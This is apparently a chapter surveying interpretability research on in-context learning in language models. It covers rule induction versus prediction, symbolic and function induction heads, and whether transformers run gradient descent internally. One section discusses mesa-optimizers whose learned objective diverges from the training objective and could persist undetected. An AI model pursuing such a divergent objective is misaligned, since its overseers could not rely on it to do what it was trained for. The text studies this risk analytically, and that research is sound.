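Learning a task can mean finding its rule or only becoming able to predict its outputs. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, compared the two in four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each input had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and the label depended on a few of them. For example, a rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify the rule uniquely.

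When the models predicted labels for new inputs directly, they were right 67% to 83% of the time. When they instead stated the rule and the experimenters applied it to the same inputs, accuracy was only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. No model named exactly the relevant attributes. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, nearly all there were. In a paired comparison, the stated rule reversed about a third or more of the predictions that a model had got right.

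One would expect this from a model that compares the query with the examples on all attributes and copies the labels of the closest ones. Such a model would often be right without finding a rule. But a model may also use a rule it cannot state, and Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computation.

For rules that required either all conditions or any one of them, the models recovered 81% to 100% once the prompt named the relevant attributes and the values that counted, so handling explicit rules is not their main difficulty. Adding one plausible but wrong value to each attribute usually made recovery much worse.

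Conversely, training can produce a model that states the rule behind its examples but fails to use it when it predicts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model only to state rules. It recovered 96% of them, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on both tasks together brought rule recovery to 97% and prediction accuracy to 98%.

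## Induction over abstract variables

A rule such as "the third item repeats the first" applies to any items, whether letters, names or nonsense syllables, so a model that picks it up from a prompt can't rely on what it knows about the items. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to look for induction over abstract variables, in which the model first predicts a role, such as "same as the first item", and then finds the token that fills it.

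### The ABA task

Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and an unfinished third:

> iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^

The items are random tokens from the model's vocabulary, and no item appears in more than one example. The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, the first example would read "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and the answer would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

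Statistics about particular tokens don't help, because nothing in training makes "ks" a likely successor of "ixe", and neither token occurs in the earlier examples. A literal induction head would make the prediction worse. The current token is "^", so the head would favor the tokens that have followed "^" so far, which are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", but not "ks". Fuzzy matching fails too, because the items have no meaning in common. The examples share only a relation between positions, which is why Gary Marcus and colleagues used sequences of the same form in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

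### Three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with the earlier items and finds a match in first place. It then carries over the place of the match instead of the token. The position now holds the variable A, "same as the first item". The same happens at the second "ptest".
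2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the final "^". They attend to the third items of the two examples, find A in both, and predict A for the unfinished example.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, use A as a pointer. They attend to the first item of the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

Under ABB, the first stage would write B, "same as the second item", and the last stage would copy "ixe".

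The first and third stages are ordinary attention with the roles of token and variable exchanged:

> symbol abstraction: match on tokens, carry the place

> retrieval: match on the variable, carry the token

The last stage therefore copies literally, but from an address the model has just computed. This works only if the model has already linked "ks" to A. Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a vector for the variable to the residual stream at "ks", much like the "binding IDs" that Feng and Steinhardt found linking people to their attributes.

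### One token in two roles

The third item "iac" is both a token and an instance of A. To find out which of the two a head conveys, the experimenters built pairs of prompts in which the same token has different roles:

| Rule | Prompt (separators omitted) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same third items and the same answer, but "iac" has the role A in the first prompt and B in the second. Suppose that an experimenter patches an activation from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activation carries only tokens, the answer should stay "ks". If it carries the role B, the model should answer with the second item of "ks ixe", which is "ixe". Since "ixe" is not the right answer to either original prompt, a shift towards it is good evidence that the patch changed the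 role. The score for a patch is how much it raises the logit of "ixe" relative to the logit of "ks".

Patches at the third items took effect in early layers, and patches at the final "^" took effect in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two prompts with the same rule but swapped "ks" and "ixe" in the unfinished example, so that only the token differed. These patches took effect in later layers. Each stage depended on relatively few heads, and the three groups of heads were largely separate. The heads also attended to the positions expected under the proposal.

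Ablation showed that the model needs all three groups of heads. When the experimenters disabled one group's heads, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result.

The heads seem to look up what filled the same place in earlier examples, which fits the name "symbolic induction" less well. A symbolic version of literal induction might instead look for earlier copies of the current variable and retrieve what followed them. Yang and colleagues tested this with longer rules such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' search vectors and keys correlated more with an item's place in its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the variable before it (0.33 and 0.29).

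All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models tested showed the same three stages and were nearly perfect at the task with ten demonstrations. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

Yang and colleagues also found the stages in Llama-3.1 70B on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. One used verbal analogies, such as "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :", where the answer is "idle". Another used strings of letters, in which "i j k" becomes "i j l". Retrieval can supply only the "k". Here the MLP layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model fetches the letter and then converts it. This fits the earlier suggestion that late MLPs turn "big" into "small" in the antonym prompt, but the team tested the MLPs only on the letter strings.

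### Are these function vector heads?

Symbolic induction heads work in the middle layers, attend mainly to the last item of each demonstration, and convey the task. FV heads do the same. Yang and colleagues compared the scores of all the heads in Llama-3.1 70B:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Symbolic induction and prefix matching | 0.11 |
| Symbolic induction and FV score | 0.86 |
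| Symbol abstraction and FV score | 0.06 |
| Symbol abstraction and FV score measured at the third items | 0.47 |

Symbolic induction heads are thus distinct from literal induction heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that they are essentially FV heads, and Feucht and colleagues use "symbolic induction heads" as another name for FV heads. The last row suggests that symbol abstraction heads first work out the relation within each demonstration, and that symbolic induction heads then combine the results at the final position to form a function vector.

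Both scores come from patching a head's output at the final position and measuring how the answer changes, which makes the correlation of 0.86 less surprising. Yang and colleagues also computed the FV scores on ABA and ABB prompts rather than on the antonyms and capital cities that researchers normally use to find FV heads. The result shows that the heads conveying this task are the symbolic induction heads, but it leaves open whether FV heads perform induction over variables when the task is translation, where it is hard to say what the variable would be.

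"FV head" and "symbolic induction head" may be two names for the same heads. The first refers to the effect of a head's output, while the second is a claim about how the head produces that output. Yin and Steinhardt found that some FV heads start out as induction heads during training, which fits the claim, but patching at the final position can't confirm it for other tasks.

### Varied training data

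Large language models already contain these heads when researchers study them, so experiments on these models cannot explain why the heads develop. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a model with two layers can learn an abstract template and complete new instances of it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch and varied both the data and the architecture. Most of their models had the size and design of the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt gave one full example of an ABA or ABB pattern and the first two items of a second example.

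They measured how far a model represents the rule separately from the tokens. For this they averaged the activations at the third item over 1,000 prompts for each rule. They then took a new ABA prompt and changed the activation at that position in every layer:

> new activation = old activation + (ABB average − ABA average)

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. More varied data raised it in four ways:

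| What varied | Least varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role in training | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The first row is the weakest evidence because models with few training examples fitted those examples but failed on new ones, so they had learned no rule for the experimenters to flip. The last row is more informative. Even when every token had appeared only as A or only as B, the models did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they could have done so by memorizing each token's role. When Li and Webb exchanged the roles at test time, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and fully restricted training failed. Models with a vocabulary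 of 10,000 tokens still passed, presumably because memorizing so many roles is harder than learning the rule.

The simpler solution is sometimes temporary. Models with 50 or 100 tokens reached high accuracy while their flip rate was still low, but the flip rate rose sharply when training continued for much longer.

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that might help with abstract rules, one at a time. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two cases and was about 90% in the third. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

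Even the transformers reproduced only part of the large models' circuit. They had symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they seem to apply the rule by a rotation. At the final position, the model keeps the two items of the unfinished example, say "ks" and "ixe", in separate parts of the residual stream. In a simplified picture, "ks" lies on a horizontal axis and "ixe" on a vertical one, and the output layer reads only the vertical axis. For ABB, the model leaves the items in place and answers "ixe". For ABA, it rotates them by 90 degrees, which puts "ks" on the vertical axis. Consistent with this, simple classifiers trained on ABA prompts and tested on ABB prompts could identify an item's role in the early layers and the correct answer in the late ones.

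The results show convincingly that varied data is important, but "symbolic mechanism" is a strong term for what the flip rate measures. A rate of 100% shows that the rule corresponds to a direction in the activations that is independent of the tokens. With two possible rules, a single on/off signal would be enough to produce this rate. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the perceptron does the task, so models with the same flip rate may use different mechanisms.

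They also report similar effects of data on a second task, in which the model is given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must output "tall". This result supports the finding about diversity but adds little evidence about abstraction, since a literal induction head could produce the answer by copying the word after the first "Bob".

### Letters that change their meaning

The ABA task requires the model to infer one relation. *In-Context Algebra*, by Todd and colleagues, presents a harder task, because each token stands for an unknown element of a mathematical group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few laws. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. One element of a group, the identity, leaves every other element unchanged when combined with it, just as adding zero leaves a number unchanged.

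Every training sequence contained 200 facts such as "cp = k", taken from groups with up to ten elements. The 16 letters received new meanings in each sequence, so "d" could be the identity in one and an ordinary element in the next. A four-layer transformer learned to complete the facts almost perfectly once it had seen enough of them. It also did so for eight-element groups absent from its training.

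Here is a short sequence of this type:

> cd = c, cp = k, ck = d

It describes a clock with four hours, where d, c, p and k stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the model doesn't know this. Todd and colleagues tested five ways to answer a new query, using sequences that contained the facts each of them needs:

| Query | Answer | Method | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| cp = | k | *Verbatim copying*: the same fact appears earlier | 100% |
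| pc = | k | *Commutative copying*: use "cp = k" with the order reversed | 98% |
| dp = | p | *Identity recognition*: "cd = c" shows that d changes nothing | 99% |
| cc = | p | *Cancellation*: c combined with d, p and k gives c, k and d, so only p is left | 97% |
| pp = | d | *Association*: if "cc = p" is also known, pp = (cc)p = c(cp) = ck = d | 60% |

One attention head does most of the verbatim and commutative copying. For verbatim copying, patching its output into a sequence without a usable fact raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91, while patching any other head's output raised it by at most 0.08. The head copies from a reversed fact only when there is no exact match. It also copies reversed facts in groups where order matters and the answer may be wrong, so it does not check whether the commutative law holds.

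Identity recognition combines two simpler operations. For "dp =", one head promotes both letters, d and p. The copying head attends to earlier facts showing that d is the identity and lowers d's score, leaving p as the answer. Pushing the model's activations towards those typical of identity facts made it give both letters of an unrelated query nearly equal scores. Adding a false fact that made one of those letters look like the identity then made the model favour the other.

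Cancellation also works by promotion and demotion:

> possible answers = letters seen in the same group − letters that the known facts rule out

Todd and colleagues found each of the two sets in its own small part of the final attention layer's output. When they swapped only the first set between two sequences, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. Narrowing down a set of candidates goes beyond matching and copying. A later section covers whether it amounts to inner search.

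Copying could solve most of the training queries. Averaged over sequence lengths, verbatim copying could solve about 68% of them and commutative copying another 12%. When Todd and colleagues excluded both, identity recognition could solve 29% of the remaining queries, cancellation a further 39% and association 17%. During training, copying appeared first and suddenly. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved together, and association came last.

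### Off-by-one addition

The algebra model practised its task throughout training. A pretrained language model has probably seen little or nothing like this one:

> 1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 =

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, all six models tested learned to add an extra one to each sum, and they improved with more demonstrations. They could not copy the complete answer because it never appeared in the demonstrations.

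Patching in Gemma-2 9B led to a circuit that resembles literal induction, but with an operation in place of the copied token:

1. At each "=", early layers have already worked out the ordinary sum, such as 2.
2. At the answer that follows, 3, a group of heads attends back to the "=" and records the discrepancy.
3. At the last "=", *function induction heads* attend to the earlier answers, pick up the discrepancy and pass on "+1".
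4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

The experiments identified the heads and the connections between them. That the second step records a discrepancy is the researchers' interpretation of these connections.

As described earlier, disabling six function induction heads made the model return to ordinary addition. To see what each head contributes, the researchers added its output to the model's computation on prompts such as "2 = 2, 3 =", which the model would normally complete with "3". For an input x, one head raised the score of x + 1, another lowered the score of x, a third lowered the score of x − 1, and a fourth raised the scores of all digits greater than x. Nine heads together produced the complete "+1".

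The same six heads also contribute to tasks that add two, shift the answer to a multiple-choice question by one letter, or move a letter two places along the alphabet. Disabling them made the model give fewer shifted answers and more ordinary ones in each task. The heads' outputs also changed with the size of the shift. The model kept some ability to shift letters with these heads disabled, so other heads must contribute to the letter tasks.

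Function induction heads and FV heads both convey an operation inferred from demonstrations, but in Llama 2 7B the two groups do not overlap. The function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the known FV heads are all before layer 20. The researchers suggest that the late heads serve tasks with a second step that the model can begin only after completing the first. Symbolic induction heads and FV heads, which may be the same, are therefore not the only route by which a demonstrated operation reaches the answer.

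Addition in base 8 exposed a limit. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so some sums look the same as in ordinary arithmetic and others need a correction. After 32 demonstrations, Gemma-2 9B handled the three possible cases very differently:

| Correction to the ordinary sum | Example | Made the right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93% |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43, not 41 | 14% |
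| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50, not 48 | 16% |

With the six heads disabled, the model never made a correction, so the heads help it shift a digit. But the model mostly failed to learn when a shift is needed.

### Symbolic reasoning or simple tasks?

Yang and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training. They see their results as evidence against the view that language models only approximate the statistics of their training data. One objection is that choosing between ABA and ABB is a very simple task.

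The task's simplicity is an advantage because a model can't succeed on random tokens by remembering associations, which would be difficult to rule out on a harder, more natural problem. The study also tests two properties of symbols. A variable should have the same representation whatever fills it, and the model should use it to point to something stored elsewhere. In the test of the first property, the heads' outputs retained some information about the tokens, but a simple classifier trained on the outputs for one set of tokens identified the rule for entirely different tokens more than 98% of the time. In the test of pointing, the retrieval heads' attention moved from the first item to the second when the rule changed.

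Simpler descriptions fit the same data. All the examples have the same length, so "the variable A" always coincides with "the first place". A model that infers "copy the first item" or "copy the second item" would pass the patching test, the ablations and the classifier test. Symbolic induction heads were found to match on place, which makes this reading more plausible. Such an instruction is still abstract, since it applies to any token, but following it requires much less than a general ability to manipulate variables. Examples of varying length, in which the repeated item has no fixed place, would help distinguish between these explanations.

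The heads also don't look like a general system that serves every relation. In such a system, we would expect the same symbolic induction heads to be important for antonyms and synonyms, but in Llama-3.1 70B the scores for these two relations had a correlation of −0.63, compared with 0.54 for ABA and ABB. Yang and colleagues interpret this as specialization within a shared three-stage strategy. That is possible, but it would mean that the relations share the order of the stages rather than the components that carry them out.

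The algebra results answer part of the objection, because one small network combined several operations on letters without fixed meanings and applied them to new groups. Its weakest method was association, the only one of the five that requires chaining facts. The model tested on base-8 addition had similar trouble when it had to infer a condition as well as an operation. These failures do not establish a limit for language models in general, since the first comes from a four-layer network and the second from a single 9-billion-parameter model. But the successes come from the same small range of models and tasks, and most require only one inferred relation or one shift.

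## In-context learning as an inner optimiser

To continue "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5", a model has to find the number to add to each sum. Machine learning usually finds numbers by optimisation, in which an algorithm starts from some value, measures the error on the examples and adjusts the value to reduce it. Transformers might do something similar during the forward pass, the single run from prompt to prediction, using the demonstrations as training data, in which case the network would contain an optimiser that nobody designed.

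### Optimizers, search and goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective is called the mesa-objective.

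Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search. Similarly, a model can answer well after a few demonstrations without optimising anything.

The safety concern is that the mesa-objective may differ from the training objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. It may learn to look for red things. If the doors are later blue, it will competently head for red objects instead.

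Olsson and colleagues pointed out that in-context learning would be an obvious place for such an optimiser to exist undetected in future models, "whether or not it does so today". They also noted that a prompt can trigger surprising and unwanted behaviour even if the model only locates something it already learned, so part of the concern remains even without an optimiser.

Discussions of inner optimization often run together three different things:

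- *Fitting parameters.* A system adjusts a number, such as the slope of a line, to reduce an error. Hubinger and colleagues count this as search, since it moves through a space of possible values. But gradient descent, the usual method, doesn't need to compare alternatives. It works out which way to move and goes there.
- *Searching over candidates.* A system scores several moves, plans or rules and picks the best. Inside a network, this is *inner search* in the strict sense. Networks that show look-ahead are better candidates for it than anything in this section.
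- *Pursuing a goal.* A system chooses outputs for their effects on the world. A network can reduce its error on the numbers in a prompt without favouring any outcome outside the prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" for whatever an optimizer optimizes, but they worry mainly about objectives that carry over to the real world. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

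### One gradient step as attention

Suppose that a prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and that the model must predict y for a new x. The simplest rule is y = wx, with a single weight w. The usual loss is

> L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on a step size η:

> new w = w − η Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

If w starts at 0, this becomes

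> new w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 · (2·1 + 4·2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

An attention head can get the same answer without ever computing w. This requires *linear attention*, which leaves out the exponential and doesn't force the attention weights to add up to one. Let the search vector be the new x, let the keys be the inputs xᵢ, and let the head copy ηyᵢ from each pair:

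> output = Σᵢ (x · xᵢ) · ηyᵢ = 0.2 · (3·1·2 + 3·2·4) = 6

Both calculations compute the same sum, but in a different order. Gradient descent combines the pairs into a weight and then applies it to the query, while attention compares the query with each input and then adds up the outputs, weighted by those comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes Σ yᵢxᵢ as the statistic that the query collects from the context. This statistic becomes the matrix estimate from the earlier account of task vectors when the inputs and outputs are vectors instead of single numbers.

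Here the head weights the outputs 2 and 4 by 0.6 and 1.2, which gives 6. These weights add up to 1.8, so the head can extrapolate beyond the examples. Fuzzy induction takes an average, so its prediction would have to lie between 2 and 4.

A gradient step can also overshoot. A step size of 0.2 gives the correct weight of 2 for inputs of 1 and 2, but it gives a weight of 8 for the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule.

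Each additional layer can take another step of gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a layer can update the data instead of a weight. With a step size of 0.1, the first step in the example gives w = 1. The layer subtracts this weight's prediction from each output, which turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (1, 1) and (2, 2). The next layer fits these remainders and adds 0.5 to the weight. The prediction for 3 rises from 3 to 4.5, and more layers would bring it closer to the correct value of 6.

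### Small transformers that learn the step

The derivation shows that suitable attention weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hubinger and colleagues expected that observing mesa-optimization in the systems of 2019 would require an artificial set-up. They also argued that varied tasks encourage mesa-optimization, because training cannot tune a separate solution for each task.

The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues fit both descriptions. Each prompt contained ten examples of its own random linear rule, which mapped ten input numbers to one output number. The network had to predict the output for another input, and no task appeared twice in training.

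On 10,000 new tasks, a trained layer of linear attention had the same error as one step of gradient descent with the best step size for those tasks. Their predictions also responded to changes in the query in almost the same way. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. Both methods deteriorated together when the inputs were larger than in training, as expected if both use a fixed step size. For one linear layer, this is about as direct as evidence of mechanism gets, because the weights match as well as the predictions.

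Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant the paper calls GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps so that later steps make faster progress. For a five-layer network, nearly perfect agreement required tuning ten numbers, two per layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the error, so it is less certain that the two use the same mechanism. Networks with standard attention and normalization also resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

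### Building a training set from a sequence

Those networks were trained directly on regression, and in most experiments each token contained both an input and its output. Neither is true of language models, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023) trained models only to predict the next item in a sequence. The items were lists of numbers from a simulated system in which each state was the previous one multiplied by a random matrix, plus a little noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, which the model had to estimate from earlier pairs of consecutive states.

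A single linear attention layer, given tokens that already combined consecutive states, again learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer version, 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss in performance. The researchers found the resulting formula hard to interpret as gradient descent, so they looked for signs of gradient descent in the activations. With each layer, the next state became easier to read from the activations, and so did a transformed version of the input that would let a single gradient step reach the best fit.

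Standard transformers, with ordinary attention and MLPs, showed the same signs. Their errors fell with context length much as the proposed algorithm's did, even though the researchers had tuned that algorithm for its own performance, not to imitate the transformers. This is weaker evidence than matching weights, because two good methods for the same regression problem will have similar errors whatever they do internally. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line, which yields the same prediction as Bayesian averaging if the prior and the noise are both Gaussian.

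The study also reinterprets induction heads. The first layer of the trained transformers joined each token to the one before it, as the previous-token head does in the induction circuit. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret this as building a training set, because each position then holds an input and its target. The two accounts differ in the next step, where an induction head copies from the closest matches and a gradient step fits a rule to all the pairs.

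Increasing the number of dimensions in the inputs helps distinguish looking up similar cases from fitting a linear rule. Close matches become rarer as dimensions are added, so lookup works less well, while fitting a linear rule hardly suffers if the number of examples grows in proportion. In the trained transformers, replacing any attention layer after the first with a linear one barely reduced performance once the inputs had enough dimensions. Linear attention lacks the exponential that sharp matching needs, so the models seem to fit a rule on these tasks.

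For words, a gradient step and an induction head may compute the same thing. If the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular, the dot product x · xᵢ of the current token with an earlier one is zero unless they are the same token. The gradient step then adds up whatever followed each earlier copy of the current token, which is what a statistical induction head does before it turns the counts into proportions. Calling such a head an optimiser adds nothing to the description of how it works.

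The account does explain why the trained models did worse than they could have on ordinary regression prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, although they improved with more examples. The first layer pairs every two neighbouring tokens, so it also treats x₂ as the target for y₁. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs. The false pairs also made performance dip before it improved, a pattern that other researchers have seen in large language models. Placing a specially trained separator token between the examples helped considerably.

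Both papers call these networks mesa-optimizers. If fitting parameters counts as search, the label is reasonable for the deeper networks, which seem to reduce an error from layer to layer. It is hard to justify for a single layer, which computes one sum and never represents the loss or a second value of the weight. None of the experiments shows a network generating several rules and choosing between them, and the only objective involved is the error on numbers in the prompt.

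### When training finds the step and when the step fails

Experiments can't show that training will always lead to this solution. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that it does under certain conditions. They studied one layer of linear attention that learns to predict sequences of the form

> xₜ₊₁ = W xₜ

where W is new for each sequence and multiplies each coordinate by a random number of absolute value one. Each coordinate therefore changes its phase but keeps its size. The proof covers training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a starting point in which the relevant matrices are diagonal. It also needs a condition on the first item of the sequence. Independent coordinates with an average of zero are enough, if certain averages of their powers are finite. The layer then ends up taking one gradient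 step from W = 0, on the squared error over all earlier pairs.

Finding the gradient step doesn't guarantee good predictions. If the coordinates of the first item come from a normal distribution with variance σ², the average ratio of the prediction to the true value approaches 1/5, however long the prompt is. The cause is the fixed step size. In long sequences, the layer multiplies the true next value of each coordinate by

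> step size · (starting value)²

The right step size for a sequence would be one divided by the squared starting value, but the layer has to use one step size for all sequences. Squared error punishes overshooting on large values most heavily, so training settles on a cautious compromise:

> step size = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²)

The squared starting value averages σ², which gives the factor of 1/5. If instead every sequence starts with a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size c, a step size of 1/c² makes every prediction exact.

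Zheng and colleagues also examined sequences that all start with a list of ones, which violates their condition. They proved that a layer trained on these sequences does not perform plain gradient descent unless the experimenter forces its matrices to stay diagonal. In simulations, the layer seemed to learn a modified version that rescales the inputs. The algorithm therefore depends on the data even in a one-layer network. Deeper attention models can also carry out faster methods, such as Newton's, according to work that Zheng and colleagues cite.

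### Do pretrained language models use gradient descent?

All of these networks are small and trained on numerical prediction. In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that GPT language models learn from demonstrations much as if they had been fine-tuned on them.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on GPT-like models with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how closely the change that demonstrations make to each attention layer's output matches the direction of the change that fine-tuning makes. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. The trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five classification datasets, and a model with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The original study had normalized the vectors before comparing them, which can give two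 unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

A second measure, based on changes in attention, supported the hypothesis more, with the trained model scoring higher than the random one on three of the five datasets and about the same on the other two. But there is also a basic mismatch in information flow, because demonstrations can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it. When Deutch and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning without this dependence, the average scores on six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, which is still low.

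Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, press the objection further. Showing that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, they argue, says little about the weights that result from training on ordinary text. They give several reasons to think that the two differ:

- *Sparse weights.* In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and search matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B. The real matrices are much less sparse.
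- *Changing weights.* GPT-J's ability to learn in context stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing, so the ability doesn't depend on one special set of weights.
- *Order.* Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples ignores their order. LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the same eight demonstrations appeared in a different order, and changed more than after training on them one at a time.

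They also compared LLaMA-7B's outputs when it was given up to eight demonstrations in the prompt with its outputs when it was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations and then given the query alone. Fine-tuning changed either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. The model also learned much more slowly from fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned accuracy on four datasets was 36% to 49% with eight examples, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%.

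Some of these points have good answers. The argument from sparse weights is the weakest, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their construction isn't unique. Only certain products of the matrices have to match, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. The weights can also change while the algorithm stays the same, as long as those products don't change.

The argument from order rules out full-batch gradient descent but not every related method. A language model reads from left to right, so its processing of an early demonstration can't depend on later ones. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that stacking gradient steps under this restriction gives a biased algorithm instead of ordinary gradient descent. Such an algorithm can depend on order, but nobody has shown that it would do so as much as LLaMA does.

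The comparison with fine-tuning tests a different hypothesis from the one the small models support. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas the gradient step in the small models fits a temporary linear rule in the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Deutch and colleagues make this distinction and limit their criticism to the stronger claim of Dai and colleagues. The fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes over the examples, while a network that takes one step per layer could take only a few dozen steps. Shen and colleagues concede that a universal equivalence may be too strong a target, and that they could not test every part of the model that might be learning.

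The evidence against the stronger claim is convincing. The weaker claim, that pretrained models fit some internal rule by gradient steps, has not been ruled out, mainly because it is hard to test. On a language task, nobody knows in advance what the rule's inputs and outputs would be.

More recent work has not closed this gap. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) gives linear regression problems to a pretrained model, TinyLlama-1.1B, and compares the model's error with that of one gradient step and of GD++. It also includes sine waves as a nonlinear test. This extends the question to a model trained on text, but matching errors would again not show which mechanism the model uses.

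Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result that sounds much stronger. For a transformer block, the effect of a prompt is exactly equal to a change in the weights of the MLP. A version with single numbers shows why. Suppose that the MLP multiplies its input by 3, and that the prompt changes this input from 2 to 4. The output is 12, which is also what the old input would give if the weight were 6:

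> 3 · 4 = (3 + 3) · 2

The general formula does the same with vectors. If a is the attention output without the prompt and a′ the output with it, the equivalent change in the weight matrix W is

> ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

As tokens arrive one by one, these changes form a sequence that looks like gradient descent. The theorem is not evidence that a language model contains an optimizer, because the network never computes these changes and the formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows from algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on some loss. The change also depends on the query, so it isn't a single update that the model could reuse. Dherin and colleagues do recover an ordinary regression loss for linear attention with suitable weights, but von Oswald and colleagues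 had already covered that case.

Designers can also build the optimizer in deliberately. The second study by von Oswald and colleagues introduced a "mesa-layer", which solves the regression problem exactly at every position instead of taking one step towards the solution. On the simulated sequences, a network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven layers. *MesaNet* (2025) develops the idea for language modelling, and its models came first or second on average in tests of recalling information from the prompt. Fitting a rule to the context evidently helps with language too, but the success of a layer built to do this doesn't show whether ordinary transformers learn to do it by themselves.

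## Pattern completion and inner search: testing the argument

A model that picks up a task from its prompt might search for a rule that fits the demonstrations, or it might only look up similar cases. The deflationary argument for lookup has three premises:

1. Induction-type heads do most in-context learning.
2. Such heads only match and copy.
3. Matching and copying is not search.

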